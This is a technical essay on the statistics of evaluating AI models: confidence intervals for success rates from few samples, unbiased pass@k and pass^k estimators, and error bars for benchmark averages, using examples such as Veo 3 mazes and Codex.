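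The Wilson interval is a good default for a chart of many tasks, since slightly correlated samples or a careless grader can undo Clopper–Pearson's coverage guarantee. Clopper–Pearson is safer when a claim depends on one end of the interval, as claims of ability and reliability do. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) points out that Wilson's coverage looks better for both limits together than for one limit alone. With one success in twelve samples, the lower limit is 1.5% for Wilson and 0.2% for Clopper–Pearson. If the true p were 1.4%, twelve samples would include at least one success 16% of the time, and the Wilson interval would then lie entirely above p. A Bayesian interval is most useful when the evaluator has real prior evidence or needs a direct probability, such as the chance that p exceeds 0.95.

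### One success, or none

Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success rate above 0 as a sign of ability. One genuine success does prove, without any statistics, that p is above 0, but this is very weak evidence of ability. A language model gives some probability to every possible next token, so unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, p is above 0 on almost any task with an acceptable answer short enough to generate. A useful claim of ability therefore has to state a threshold higher than 0 that p exceeds.

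For the five Veo 3 tasks with one success in twelve, the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.2% to 38%, which means a user would need between about 3 and 470 attempts on average to get a good clip. Further successes raise the lower limit quickly. The next table uses *one-sided* 95% limits, which put the whole 5% risk of error on one side, because the claim is only that p is at least some value.

| Successes in 12 | p is at least |
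|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 12% |

Veo 3's two successes in twelve samples on the mouse-and-cheese maze show that it solves the maze more than about 3% of the time. An evaluator would need at least four successes in twelve to claim a success rate above 10%.

Zero successes are just as hard to interpret. A model with p = 0.1 fails twelve times in a row with probability 0.9¹², or 28%, and a model with p = 0.2 does so 7% of the time. Twelve failures can rule out a success probability much above one in four for that prompt and those settings, but they can't show that the model is unable to do the task.

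With only six clips per prompt, a success rate of zero is even weaker evidence that a model can't do a task. Guo and colleagues sorted their cases into good, moderate and bad. Every bad case has a success rate of zero, and they take the non-zero rates among the other cases as signs of "some potential" for visual reasoning. But a model with p = 0.2 fails six times in a row 26% of the time, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for 0 of 6 reaches 46%. Some of the bad cases could therefore have a higher p than some of the moderate ones.

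### Twelve out of twelve

A success rate near 1 doesn't establish reliability when it comes from 12 samples. The interval for 12 of 12 is 74% to 100%, so Veo 3 could fail one time in four or five even on tasks with a perfect score, such as showing robot hands opening a jar. A model with a 20% failure rate gets a perfect score 7% of the time, and one with a 10% failure rate does so 28% of the time.

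Veo 3 detected edges in eleven of twelve attempts. The interval for that score is 62% to nearly 100%, which includes almost all of the interval for a perfect score. In a survey of 62 tasks, if each interval has exactly 95% coverage, about three will not contain the true p, and nobody can tell which ones.

### How many clean samples a reliability claim needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that p is at least 95%. A model with p exactly 0.95 produces n successes in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 54% for twelve samples and 36% for twenty. A slightly worse model could also easily succeed on every sample in runs this short. The evaluator needs enough consecutive successes that a model below the target would rarely produce them. At one-sided 95% confidence, the required number is the smallest n with 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which is 59.

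For any target t, the condition tⁿ ≤ 0.05 gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(t). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(t) is close to −(1 − t) when t is near 1, the required n is roughly 3/(1 − t). Conversely, n samples without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications.

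| Claim: p is at least | Clean samples needed | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 15 |
| 90% | 29 | 30 |
| 95% | 59 | 60 |
| 99% | 299 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 3,000 |

Eypasch and colleagues give the 3/n rule for more than 30 cases. With twelve samples and no failures, it puts the highest plausible failure rate at 25%, while the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives 22%. With three samples and no failures, the rule gives a useless 100%, while the exact formula gives 63%. The exact formula is simple enough to use every time.

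Supporting a claim of 99% reliability on each of the 62 Veo 3 tasks would take 18,538 clips, slightly more than the 18,384 that Wiedemer and colleagues generated for their whole study.

A good model will often fail the test too, since one with p = 0.99 completes 59 samples without an error only 55% of the time. An evaluator who expects an occasional failure can draw 93 samples and allow one failure, which supports the same 95% claim. A 99% claim requires 473 samples with one failure allowed. The evaluator has to choose the plan before sampling. If they aim for 59 clean samples, see one failure, and then extend the run to 93, a model with p = 0.95 has two ways to pass, and its probability of passing rises from just under 5% to about 7.5%.

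Multiplying limits from the rule of three also compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose an agent's job has two independent steps, and each step succeeds in twelve of twelve tests. The exact lower limit for each step is 78%, and multiplying the two gives 61% for the whole job. But the evaluator could pair the tests into twelve complete jobs, all successful, which would give a lower limit of 78% for the job as well. The 61% figure assumes that both steps' success rates are at their lower limits, which is much less likely than either one being that low.

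### What a prior can add

A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has the same effect as adding *a* successes and *b* failures to the data. After *c* successes in *n* samples, the posterior mean is (*c* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*), so the prior carries as much weight as *a* + *b* samples. Here are three priors applied to twelve successes in twelve samples. The Jeffreys interval is extended to 1, as is usual when every sample succeeds.

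| Prior | Worth in samples | Average estimate of p | 95% interval | Chance that p is at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 0.93 | 0.753 to 0.998 | 49% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.815 to 1 | 74% |
| Earlier evidence, Beta(18, 2) | 20 | 0.94 | 0.833 to 0.992 | 46% |

Statisticians offer both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior as neutral starting points, but they give quite different answers to the question in the last column. Before any sampling, the uniform prior gives a 5% chance that p is at least 0.95, and the Jeffreys prior gives 14%. Twelve samples are too few to remove that difference. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of such conflicts when an event has not yet occurred, and argues for a prior explicitly based on what the analyst knows. The choice of prior can also greatly change the number of samples needed. To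 be 95% sure that p is at least 0.95, an evaluator needs 58 successes with no failures under the uniform prior, one fewer than without any prior, but only about 38 under the Jeffreys prior.

The third prior could come from a test of the model's previous version on the same task, with 18 successes in 20 attempts. Using those results at full weight assumes that the update left p unchanged, which is usually what the new test is meant to check. A cautious evaluator might count them at half weight, as Beta(9, 1). Although meant to be cautious, this discount raises the chance that p is at least 0.95 from 46% to 66%, because it also halves the weight of the two old failures.

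Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the results alone determine the error bars, and they note that more specific priors can be arbitrary or hard to justify. But ignoring good evidence about p can make the intervals worse. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) shows that intervals designed for p near 0 or 1 can be both shorter and more accurate than Wilson or Jeffreys intervals if p is in fact near 0 or 1, though their coverage can be bad if it isn't.

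A prior is easiest to defend when it comes from samples on the same task, with the same grader and a similar model, and when the evaluator fixes it before seeing the new results. Results on other tasks can also inform it, but only with assumptions about how similar the tasks are. Publishing the number of correct samples, c, and the total number of samples, n, lets readers substitute their own prior. For an internal decision, such as whether to draw another fifty samples from a model, a well-founded prior lets the team use what it already knows. For a public claim of reliability, the new samples should be sufficient evidence without the prior, because a reader who doubts the model will probably doubt the prior too.

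## At least one success, and success every time

The success probability p describes one attempt. If attempts are independent and p stays the same, it also settles what happens over k attempts at the same task. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and all k succeed with probability p^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Both equal p when k = 1, and they move apart quickly as k grows.

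| p | pass@4 | pass@10 | pass^4 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | 65% | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 99.9% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 99.99% | almost 100% | 66% | 35% |
| 0.99 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 96% | 90% |

On a single task, pass@10 hardly distinguishes a model that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds 99 times in 100. It does distinguish weak models from each other, giving about 10% at p = 0.01 and 65% at p = 0.1. In contrast, pass^10 varies widely among strong models but is close to zero for any p up to 0.5.

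### Where the measures come from, and what each is for

*SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that translated pseudocode into C++ and tested the result. It reports the "success rate at B", the share of programs the system got right within a budget of B trials. With 100 trials the best method reached 44.7%, against about 25% for the most likely translation alone. The system tried candidates in order of probability and used compiler errors to decide what to try next, so the trials weren't independent samples and the pass@k formula doesn't apply to them.

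Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credit Kulal's team with the measure but apply it to independent samples, as evaluators have mostly done since. They tested Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, on 164 Python problems, with 200 samples per problem and values of k up to 100.

Their results also show how much pass@k depends on having a way to recognise the good output. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% when any of 100 samples could count. Chen and colleagues describe the second figure as letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best sample. When they instead picked the sample whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, which doesn't require the tests, the model solved 44.5%. A programmer without the tests who chose samples this way would have got about a sixth of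 the benefit of the other 99 samples.

Pass@k suits tasks where a checker can pick out the good output and failures do little harm, such as writing code that has a test suite.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* for work where every attempt must succeed. In their benchmark, an agent acts as a customer service worker for a shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer, the agent looks up and changes records through software tools, and the grader compares the final database with the one correct outcome. Repeating a task keeps the customer's situation the same but changes the wording of the conversation, so pass^k measures whether the agent handles essentially the same request correctly every time.

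### Counting groups of samples

Given n samples, the standard estimators use every possible group of k. An evaluator could instead estimate pass^k by checking whether the first k samples all succeeded, which gives the right answer on average but wastes the other n − k samples.

Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, and count C(a, k) as zero when a is smaller than k. With c successes among the n samples, C(c, k) of the groups contain only successes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures. The estimates are the shares of groups with the desired property:

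pass^k ≈ C(c, k)/C(n, k) and pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

Both estimators are unbiased. Any group chosen before anyone looks at the results is k independent attempts, so the chance that all of them succeed is p^k. The groups overlap, but this doesn't affect the average of their expected values, which is still p^k. The same argument applied to failures gives the result for pass@k.

Take nine successes in twelve samples and k = 4. There are 495 groups of four, and 126 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 126/495, or 0.25. If the model had succeeded three times instead, 126 groups would contain only failures, and the estimate of pass@4 would be 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. The same ratio can be written as a product,

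(9/12) · (8/11) · (7/10) · (6/9),

which is the chance of drawing four successes in a row when no sample goes back into the pool. Chen and colleagues compute their estimator one factor at a time in a similar way, because with 200 samples the binomial coefficients themselves become too large to handle accurately.

Neither estimator exists when k is greater than n. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) points out that every task in the benchmark therefore needs at least k samples, and that estimates for k above n require extra assumptions.

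### Why not plug in the observed rate?

Substituting c/n for p in the definitions biases the estimates. With nine successes in twelve samples, it gives a pass^4 of 0.75⁴, or 0.32, whereas counting groups gives 0.25. With three successes in twelve, it gives a pass@4 of 0.68, whereas counting groups gives 0.75.

Squaring the observed success rate overestimates pass^2 on average, as an example with two samples shows. Let p = 0.5 and k = 2, so the true pass^2 is 0.25. The two samples have four equally likely outcomes, with observed rates of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. These rates average 0.5, which equals p, but their squares average (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 1)/4 = 0.375, which is 50% too high. Counting the groups of two in which both samples succeed gives 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the same outcomes, which averages the correct 0.25.

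The curve p^k bends upwards, so an observed success rate that is too high raises the estimate more than one that is too low by the same amount lowers it. Using the observed rate as p therefore overstates pass^k on average. The curve for pass@k bends downwards, so the same substitution understates pass@k on average. Both biases follow from Jensen's inequality.

Milletarì and Kundu give another way to see it. Raising c/n to the power k is the same as drawing k samples from the pool with replacement. Four such draws from a pool of twelve include at least one repeated sample 43% of the time, and the procedure counts that sample's agreement with itself as evidence of consistency.

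The size of the error depends on n, so results are hard to compare between teams that use different numbers of samples. Suppose p = 0.25, so that the true pass@4 is 0.68. The plugged-in estimate averages 0.54 with four samples, 0.63 with twelve and 0.65 with twenty. If a team moved from four samples to twenty, an unchanged model would appear to improve by 11 percentage points on average. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern, and the gap remained even when n was more than five times k.

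On a single task, the unbiased estimator is no more accurate than plugging in. With n = 12, k = 4 and p = 0.75, the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) is 0.23 for both methods, because plugging in has slightly less noise, which offsets its bias. The unbiased estimator is better when averaging over many tasks. Over 50 such tasks, the noise in the mean falls to about 0.03, while the bias of plugging in stays at 0.05.

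### How noisy the estimates are

In 2025, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, in *Don't Pass@k*, complained that pass@k had no closed-form variance, so evaluators had to estimate its uncertainty by resampling their data. Milletarì and Kundu derived an exact formula in November 2026 from the classical theory of averages over subsets. For pass^k it is

The variance is Σ [C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r)/C(n, k)] · (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k)), where r runs from 1 to k.

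The estimate is an average over groups, so its variance is the average covariance between two groups picked at random. If the groups have no samples in common, they are independent and their covariance is zero. If they share r samples, they contain 2k − r different samples, which all succeed with probability p^(2k − r). The covariance is this probability minus p^(2k), the probability for independent groups. The fraction in square brackets is the chance that two random groups share exactly r samples. For pass@k, the same formula holds with 1 − p in place of p.

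With n = 12 and k = 4, two random groups usually have one or two samples in common, and they share none only 14% of the time. For p = 0.75, the true pass^4 is 0.32 and the formula gives a standard error of 0.23. Splitting the twelve samples into three separate groups of four would give a standard error of 0.27, so using all 495 possible groups helps, but much less than 495 independent groups would.

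The problem gets worse as k approaches n, because there are fewer groups and they overlap more. The table shows the estimates that twelve samples can produce when most of them succeed.

| Successes out of 12 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 | pass^12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 0 |

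At k = 12 only one group exists, so the estimate for a task is always 0 or 1. A model with p = 0.9 has a true pass^12 of 0.28, so its estimate will be 1 in 28% of evaluations and 0 in the rest. This estimate is unbiased but nearly useless for that one task. At k = 8, one failure lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.33.

Estimates of pass@k jump in the same way at the low end. With twelve samples, the estimated pass@10 is 0 for no successes, 0.83 for one, and 0.98 for two. Veo 3 solved the maze with the mouse and the cheese in two of twelve videos, so its estimated pass@10 is 0.98. A reader who saw only that figure would think the model could solve the maze reliably.

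Evaluators often accept this coarseness to save money. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) remark in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* that n is typically set equal to k. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making n two to four times k, after calculating the worst case over all values of p. For a set of 974 programming problems, the resulting 95% margin is at most 2 percentage points. That advice is sound for a large benchmark, where the noise averages out, but on a single task with n = 12 and k = 4, within the recommended range, the standard error can still reach 0.26.

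In practice p is unknown, and Milletarì and Kundu substitute c/n for it in the variance formula. As they warn, this gives a standard error of zero after no successes or twelve out of twelve, the same fault that the textbook interval has. For one task there is a simple way round it. Since pass@k and pass^k both rise with p, an evaluator can compute a confidence interval for p and put its two ends into the definitions:

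| Result | Clopper–Pearson interval for p | Measure | Resulting interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 12 | 43% to 95% | pass^4 | 3% to 80% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | pass^4 | 29% to 100% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | pass^10 | 5% to 100% |
| 2 of 12 | 2% to 48% | pass@10 | 19% to 99.9% |

So a model with a perfect score on twelve samples might still succeed on ten attempts in a row only one time in twenty. The bottom row is the mouse and cheese example again, and we can no longer have most of the confidence we had in that 0.98.

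### First each task, then the average

A benchmark's pass^k is the average of pass^k over its tasks. Raising the benchmark's average success rate to the kth power gives a different number. Suppose one task has a success rate of 1 and another has 0.5. Their pass^4 values are 1 and 0.06, which average 0.53. Their average success rate is 0.75, and its fourth power is 0.32.

For pass@k, calculating from the mean success rate gives an overestimate instead. If the two tasks have p = 0 and p = 0.5, their pass@4 values average 0.47, but the mean rate of 0.25 gives 0.68. The second figure is too high because it assumes both tasks are moderately hard, when no number of retries helps on the task the model can't do.

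Jensen's inequality also explains why plugging in c/n for each task makes pass^k too high, while using the overall mean makes it too low. Differences between tasks raise the average of p^k. Sampling noise adds false differences to the c/n values, and using the overall mean removes the real ones.

The figure of 0.32, or 0.75⁴, is the probability that the agent serves four customers correctly when each brings a task picked separately at random from the two. The average pass^4 of 0.53 is the probability that it serves all four correctly when they bring the *same* task, itself picked at random. The lower number is more useful for a company whose customers bring varied tasks and whose main concern is getting through a day without mistakes. Average pass^k is the better guide to whether the agent behaves consistently when the same request comes back.

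Models with the same average success rate can have very different values of both measures if their successes are spread differently across tasks. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) compares a model that has p = 0.5 on every problem with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. At k = 4, the first has a pass@k of 94% and a pass^k of 6%, while the second has 50% for both.

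The best sampling temperature can depend on k for the same reason. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100. This can't happen on a single task, since whatever raises p also raises pass@100. It can happen in the average if a higher temperature lowers p on the easy problems and lifts it slightly above zero on some hard ones. Pass@100 then barely falls on the easy problems but rises noticeably on those hard ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to the greater diversity of the samples, which fits this account. A pass@1 and a pass@100 from the same paper may therefore describe a model at two different temperatures.

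### Veo 3 in the maze

For each of 50 mazes on a 5×5 grid, Wiedemer and colleagues made ten videos with Veo 3 and ten with its predecessor, Veo 2. A program checked whether a red circle reached the green goal without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes in at least one of its ten videos (pass@10), and Veo 2 solved 14%.

Here n and k are both 10, so each maze counts as 1 if any of its videos succeeded and as 0 otherwise. Veo 3 solved 39 of the 50 mazes at least once, and Veo 2 solved 7. Veo 3 is therefore a large improvement for somebody who can make ten videos and check them. Pass@10 is also a fair measure for mazes, because a program can check for illegal moves without knowing the solution.

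The 78% is much less informative about how often a single video succeeds. If each of the 39 mazes had exactly one good video, then 39 of the 500 videos succeeded, a rate of 7.8%. If all ten videos succeeded on each of them, the rate was 78%. If every maze had the same p, a pass@10 of 78% would correspond to a p of about 14%. Wiedemer and colleagues report that Veo 3 benefited from repeated attempts, which rules out the top of this range, but most of it remains possible. The same uncertainty applies to Veo 2, whose rate for single videos could be anywhere from 1.4% to 14%. The number of successes for each maze would settle this without more videos.

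False successes alone could produce a figure as low as Veo 2's. If Veo 2 had never solved a maze, a program that wrongly accepted 1.5% of failed videos would have given it a pass@10 of 14%. This probably didn't happen, because Veo 2 mostly failed by making illegal moves early in the video, which should be easy to detect.

Wiedemer and colleagues use the name pass@10 more loosely for some other tasks. Veo 3's 0.77 for edge detection is an average accuracy score, not a probability of success. For each picture, they took the accuracy of whichever of ten attempts best matched a human-drawn map of the edges, then averaged across pictures.

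They also cite the rise from pass@1 to pass@10, which shows no sign of a plateau, as a reason to expect that further training and better use of repeated attempts will improve performance. The rise is weak evidence, because pass@k has to increase with k on every task where p lies strictly between 0 and 1. A large rise does show that good outputs exist for a selection method to find. But Milletarì and Kundu point out that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the present model, and that it neither predicts nor limits what the model could do after more training.

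### Requiring some of the attempts to succeed

Many uses fall between needing one success and needing all of them. Liu and colleagues proposed G-Pass@k for these cases. The evaluator chooses a share τ (the Greek letter tau), and the measure gives the probability that at least that share of k attempts succeed. Let m be τk, rounded up to a whole number. The estimate for one task again counts groups:

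G-Pass@k = Σ C(c, j) · C(n − c, k − j)/C(n, k), with j running from m to k.

Each term is the share of groups with exactly j successes. When τ is close to 0, one success is enough and the result is pass@k. When τ = 1, the result is pass^k. Nine successes in twelve samples give these estimates for k = 4:

| Successes required out of 4 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| at least 1 | 1.00 |
| at least 2 | 0.98 |
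| at least 3 | 0.76 |
| all 4 | 0.25 |

The estimate in the top row is exactly 1 because only three of the samples are failures, so every group of four includes at least one success.

To avoid choosing a single threshold, Liu and colleagues also average over all the required counts above half of k, and call the result mG-Pass@k. For k = 4, these counts are 3 and 4, and the average is 0.51. They tested language models on mathematics with k = 16 and 48 samples per problem.

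Majority voting, which takes the most common answer among k attempts, is certain to be right when more than half of the attempts are right. G-Pass@k with a threshold of more than half is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy of majority voting. Other thresholds are harder to connect with a practical use, and the choice of threshold can greatly change the result. For example, a model with p = 0.75 gets at least half of 16 attempts right 99% of the time, at least three quarters right 63% of the time, and all of them right 1% of the time.

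As k grows, G-Pass@k on a task approaches 1 if p is above τ and 0 if p is below it. *Beyond Pass@k* uses this limit directly in Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which p is at least τ. Cover@0.8, for example, is easy to interpret as the share of tasks that the model solves at least 80% of the time. But Cover@τ depends on the true p of every task, which observed rates estimate poorly when there are few samples. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) notes that with n samples and a threshold of at most 1/n, the observed rate passes exactly when at least one sample succeeds, which is the event that pass@k already counts. With twelve samples and a threshold of 5%, a single success is enough, so a task with a true p of 1% will pass 11% of the time.

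## Averaging over tasks and stating the error

A benchmark's headline score is usually the average of the observed success rates on its tasks. If every task has the same number of samples, this equals total successes divided by total samples. Otherwise the two can differ. Suppose a model succeeds on all 12 samples of one task and none of the 3 samples of another. Averaging the rates weights the tasks equally and gives 0.5, but dividing total successes by total samples gives 12/15 = 0.8, because the first task has four times as many samples. The formulas below assume n samples on each of M tasks.

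### Two targets for one score

The same average can estimate either of two quantities that NIST distinguishes. Benchmark accuracy, called the *fixed-task average* below, is the mean of p over the M tasks in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy, or the *population average* μ, is the mean of p over the task population.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives two cases where only the fixed tasks matter: a driving theory test with public questions, and famous open problems such as P versus NP. Wang argues that on most benchmarks, people care about the underlying ability rather than the particular questions, so they need the population average.

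The population average and the fixed-task average can differ no matter how many samples the evaluator draws per task. Milletarì and Kundu imagine a population of two tasks. The agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on the first, which makes up 75% of requests, and with probability 0.8 on the second, which makes up the other 25%, so the population average is 0.35. A benchmark that contains each task once has a fixed-task average of 0.5, and drawing more samples only makes the estimate of that 0.5 more precise.

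### The error for each target

With the tasks fixed, the score varies only because of luck in the samples. The observed rate on task i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. The samples on different tasks are independent, so these variances add up, and dividing the sum of the rates by M divides its variance by M²:

variance for the fixed tasks = (1/M²) · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n = q/(Mn),

where q is the within-task variance, the average of p(1 − p).

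For the population average, it also matters which tasks happened to end up in the benchmark. The law of total variance splits the variance of the score into two parts. One is the average variance of the score once the tasks are known, which is q/(Mn) again, with q now averaged over the population. The other is the variance of the score's expected value from one set of tasks to another. That expected value is the average of M true success probabilities. If the tasks are independent random draws and their success probabilities have variance v, the average has variance v/M. Together,

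variance for the population = v/M + q/(Mn).

The standard error is the square root of the variance in each case. Drawing more samples per task shrinks q/(Mn) towards zero, but only adding more tasks can reduce v/M.

The two variances v and q add up to μ(1 − μ), because q is μ minus the average of p², and v is the average of p² minus μ². With one sample per task, the variance of the score is therefore μ(1 − μ)/M however the total is split between v and q, but the split determines how much extra samples per task help. In BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests, NIST found that language models averaged roughly 83% on both word problems about tables and questions about logical validity. Compared with the validity questions, the table problems had more consistent results on any one question but larger differences between questions. Repeated sampling would therefore do less to reduce the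 population error for the table problems.

The two targets are closer together when the population of tasks is finite. If the M tasks are a random selection from a population of P, the v/M term is multiplied by roughly 1 − M/P. When the benchmark contains the whole population, the term is zero and the two targets are the same.

### Treating every sample as an independent task

Samples on the same task share its success probability, so the Mn samples are not independent evidence about the population. A common mistake is to treat them as independent and compute the standard error as √[μ(1 − μ)/(Mn)].

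Milletarì and Kundu show the consequences in a simulation of 20 tasks, whose success probabilities they drew uniformly between 0 and 1. With 20 attempts per task, the average was 0.48 whether they kept the tasks separate or pooled all 400 attempts. The standard error was 0.073 with separate tasks (95% interval 0.34 to 0.63) and 0.025 with pooled attempts (0.43 to 0.53). When the tasks are treated as fixed, so that only the sampling of attempts contributes error, the standard error was 0.020.

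The formulas give similar values for 20 tasks of this kind, since v = 1/12 and q = 1/6:

| Samples per task | Error, fixed tasks | Error, population | Pooled calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.076 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.068 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.065 | 0.011 |

The pooled figure is correct for the population only when each task has a single sample, and it is a little too large for the fixed tasks. The true population variance exceeds the pooled one by the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ = v/(v + q). Correlated samples on one task multiply the variance by the same factor. With ρ = 1/3 and 20 samples per task, the factor is 7.3, so the pooled standard error is too small by a factor of 2.7.

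A pooled 95% interval would contain the population average only about 53% of the time with 20 samples per task, and about 26% of the time with 100. Drawing more samples per task makes the pooled interval look more precise, but it also makes the interval more likely to miss the population average.

Running the whole benchmark several times and reporting the spread of the scores leads to a similar error. Wang considers a model that always gives the same answers and gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Every rerun scores 50, but a new set of 100 questions would typically move the score by about 5. Wang says some leading evaluations report only the spread between runs.

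### Calculating the error from results

Nobody knows v and q in practice, but the population error doesn't require separate estimates of them. With observed rates rᵢ and average r̄, it is

√[Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²/(M − 1)] / √M.

The observed rates vary across tasks because the true probabilities differ and because the samples are noisy. The variance of the observed rates is therefore v + q/n on average, and dividing it by M gives exactly the variance needed. The same calculation works for average pass@k or pass^k if each task's unbiased estimate replaces rᵢ.

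For the fixed tasks, the standard error is

√[Σ rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)/(n − 1)] / M.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n compensates for the fact that r(1 − r) is smaller on average than p(1 − p). The formula needs at least two samples per task, because the variation between samples can't be estimated from just one. An evaluator with one sample per task can use √[r̄(1 − r̄)/M] instead, which tends to overstate the fixed-task error.

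The choice of target can change the published margin severalfold. Grau García and colleagues drew 16 programs per task on HumanEval, the set of 164 Python problems that OpenAI used to test Codex, and reported that their model scored 69.3%, with a margin of 1.0 point either way. They call this a "fixed-task sampling interval" and state that it excludes uncertainty over task selection. That margin implies a q of about 0.07, which leaves about 0.14 for v, so the 95% margin for a population of similar problems would be about 6 points either way. Their label is correct, but a reader who overlooked it would think the score measures Python programming in general far more precisely than it does.

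The *bootstrap* is an alternative to the formulas. To estimate the population error, the evaluator draws M tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and averages their observed rates. The evaluator repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. All the samples from a drawn task must be kept together. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that resamples whole groups in this way. To estimate the fixed-task error, the evaluator keeps every task and redraws the samples within each one. With three samples per task, the resulting standard error is about 18% too small. Redrawing both tasks and samples counts the sampling noise twice.

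Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions. The bootstrap is more useful for statistics whose standard error has no simple formula, such as the median of the task rates.

### Tasks that share a source

The term v/M also assumes that the tasks are independent of one another. Reading tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, because a model that misunderstands the passage may get several of them wrong. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences. Call each group of related tasks a cluster. The evaluator takes each task's difference from the average score, adds up the differences within each cluster, and squares each cluster's total:

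clustered standard error = (1/M) · √[Σ over clusters (Σ within the cluster (rᵢ − r̄))²].

If the rates in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, their differences from it add up before they are squared, and the standard error grows. If the rates are unrelated, the differences largely cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

Miller computed both versions for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests, and MGSM repeats the same school mathematics questions in several languages. The errors are in points:

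| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The threefold difference on DROP means that its 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H the adjustment hardly matters, so questions that share a source do not always need a large correction. Chandrahas attributes the threefold figure to sampling the same item repeatedly, but in Miller's data it comes from questions that share a passage.

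Repeated sampling also creates clusters, each made up of one task's samples. Applying the clustered formula to all Mn results, grouped by task, gives almost exactly the standard error of the per-task rates. If tasks share passages, grouping all the results by passage accounts for both kinds of dependence.

### When there are too few tasks for the normal approximation

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors assumes that the average is approximately normally distributed, which the central limit theorem justifies when there are many independent tasks. Bowyer and colleagues argue against relying on the theorem for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks, though they don't give an exact threshold. Such benchmarks are common. The AIME mathematics competition has 15 problems, and MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, has 75 tasks. Benchmarks are often this small partly because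 expert-made tasks are expensive. One set of 510 labelled legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million.

The 92.5% coverage they found for textbook intervals at size 100 also applies to a benchmark of 100 questions with one answer each. An exact calculation for the same set-up gives about 77% with 10 questions and 50% with 3. Bootstrap intervals also had too little coverage. If every result in a small benchmark is a success, every resampled benchmark is perfect too, so the interval has zero width.

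More samples per task can't fix this. Suppose a model always solves 95% of the tasks in a population and never solves the other 5%. A benchmark of 20 randomly chosen tasks has a 36% chance of including none that the model can't solve. In that case, every observed rate will be 1, and both the formula and the bootstrap will give an interval of 100% to 100%, however many samples the evaluator draws per task.

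A simple safeguard is to use only one sample from each task, chosen without looking at the results. If the tasks are independent random draws, each of these samples succeeds with probability μ, so the coin-flip model applies exactly and the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals can be used again. Twenty successes on twenty tasks give a Clopper–Pearson interval of 83% to 100%, which includes the true 95%. The drawback is that this method ignores all the other samples.

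Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian model for questions grouped by passage works equally well for samples grouped by task, and it can use every sample. It assumes that each task's success probability comes from a Beta(dμ, d(1 − μ)) distribution, which has mean μ. A larger d means that the tasks' success probabilities are more alike. The method draws 10,000 pairs of μ and d from a prior, weights each pair by the probability of the observed counts under that pair, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted values of μ as the interval for μ.

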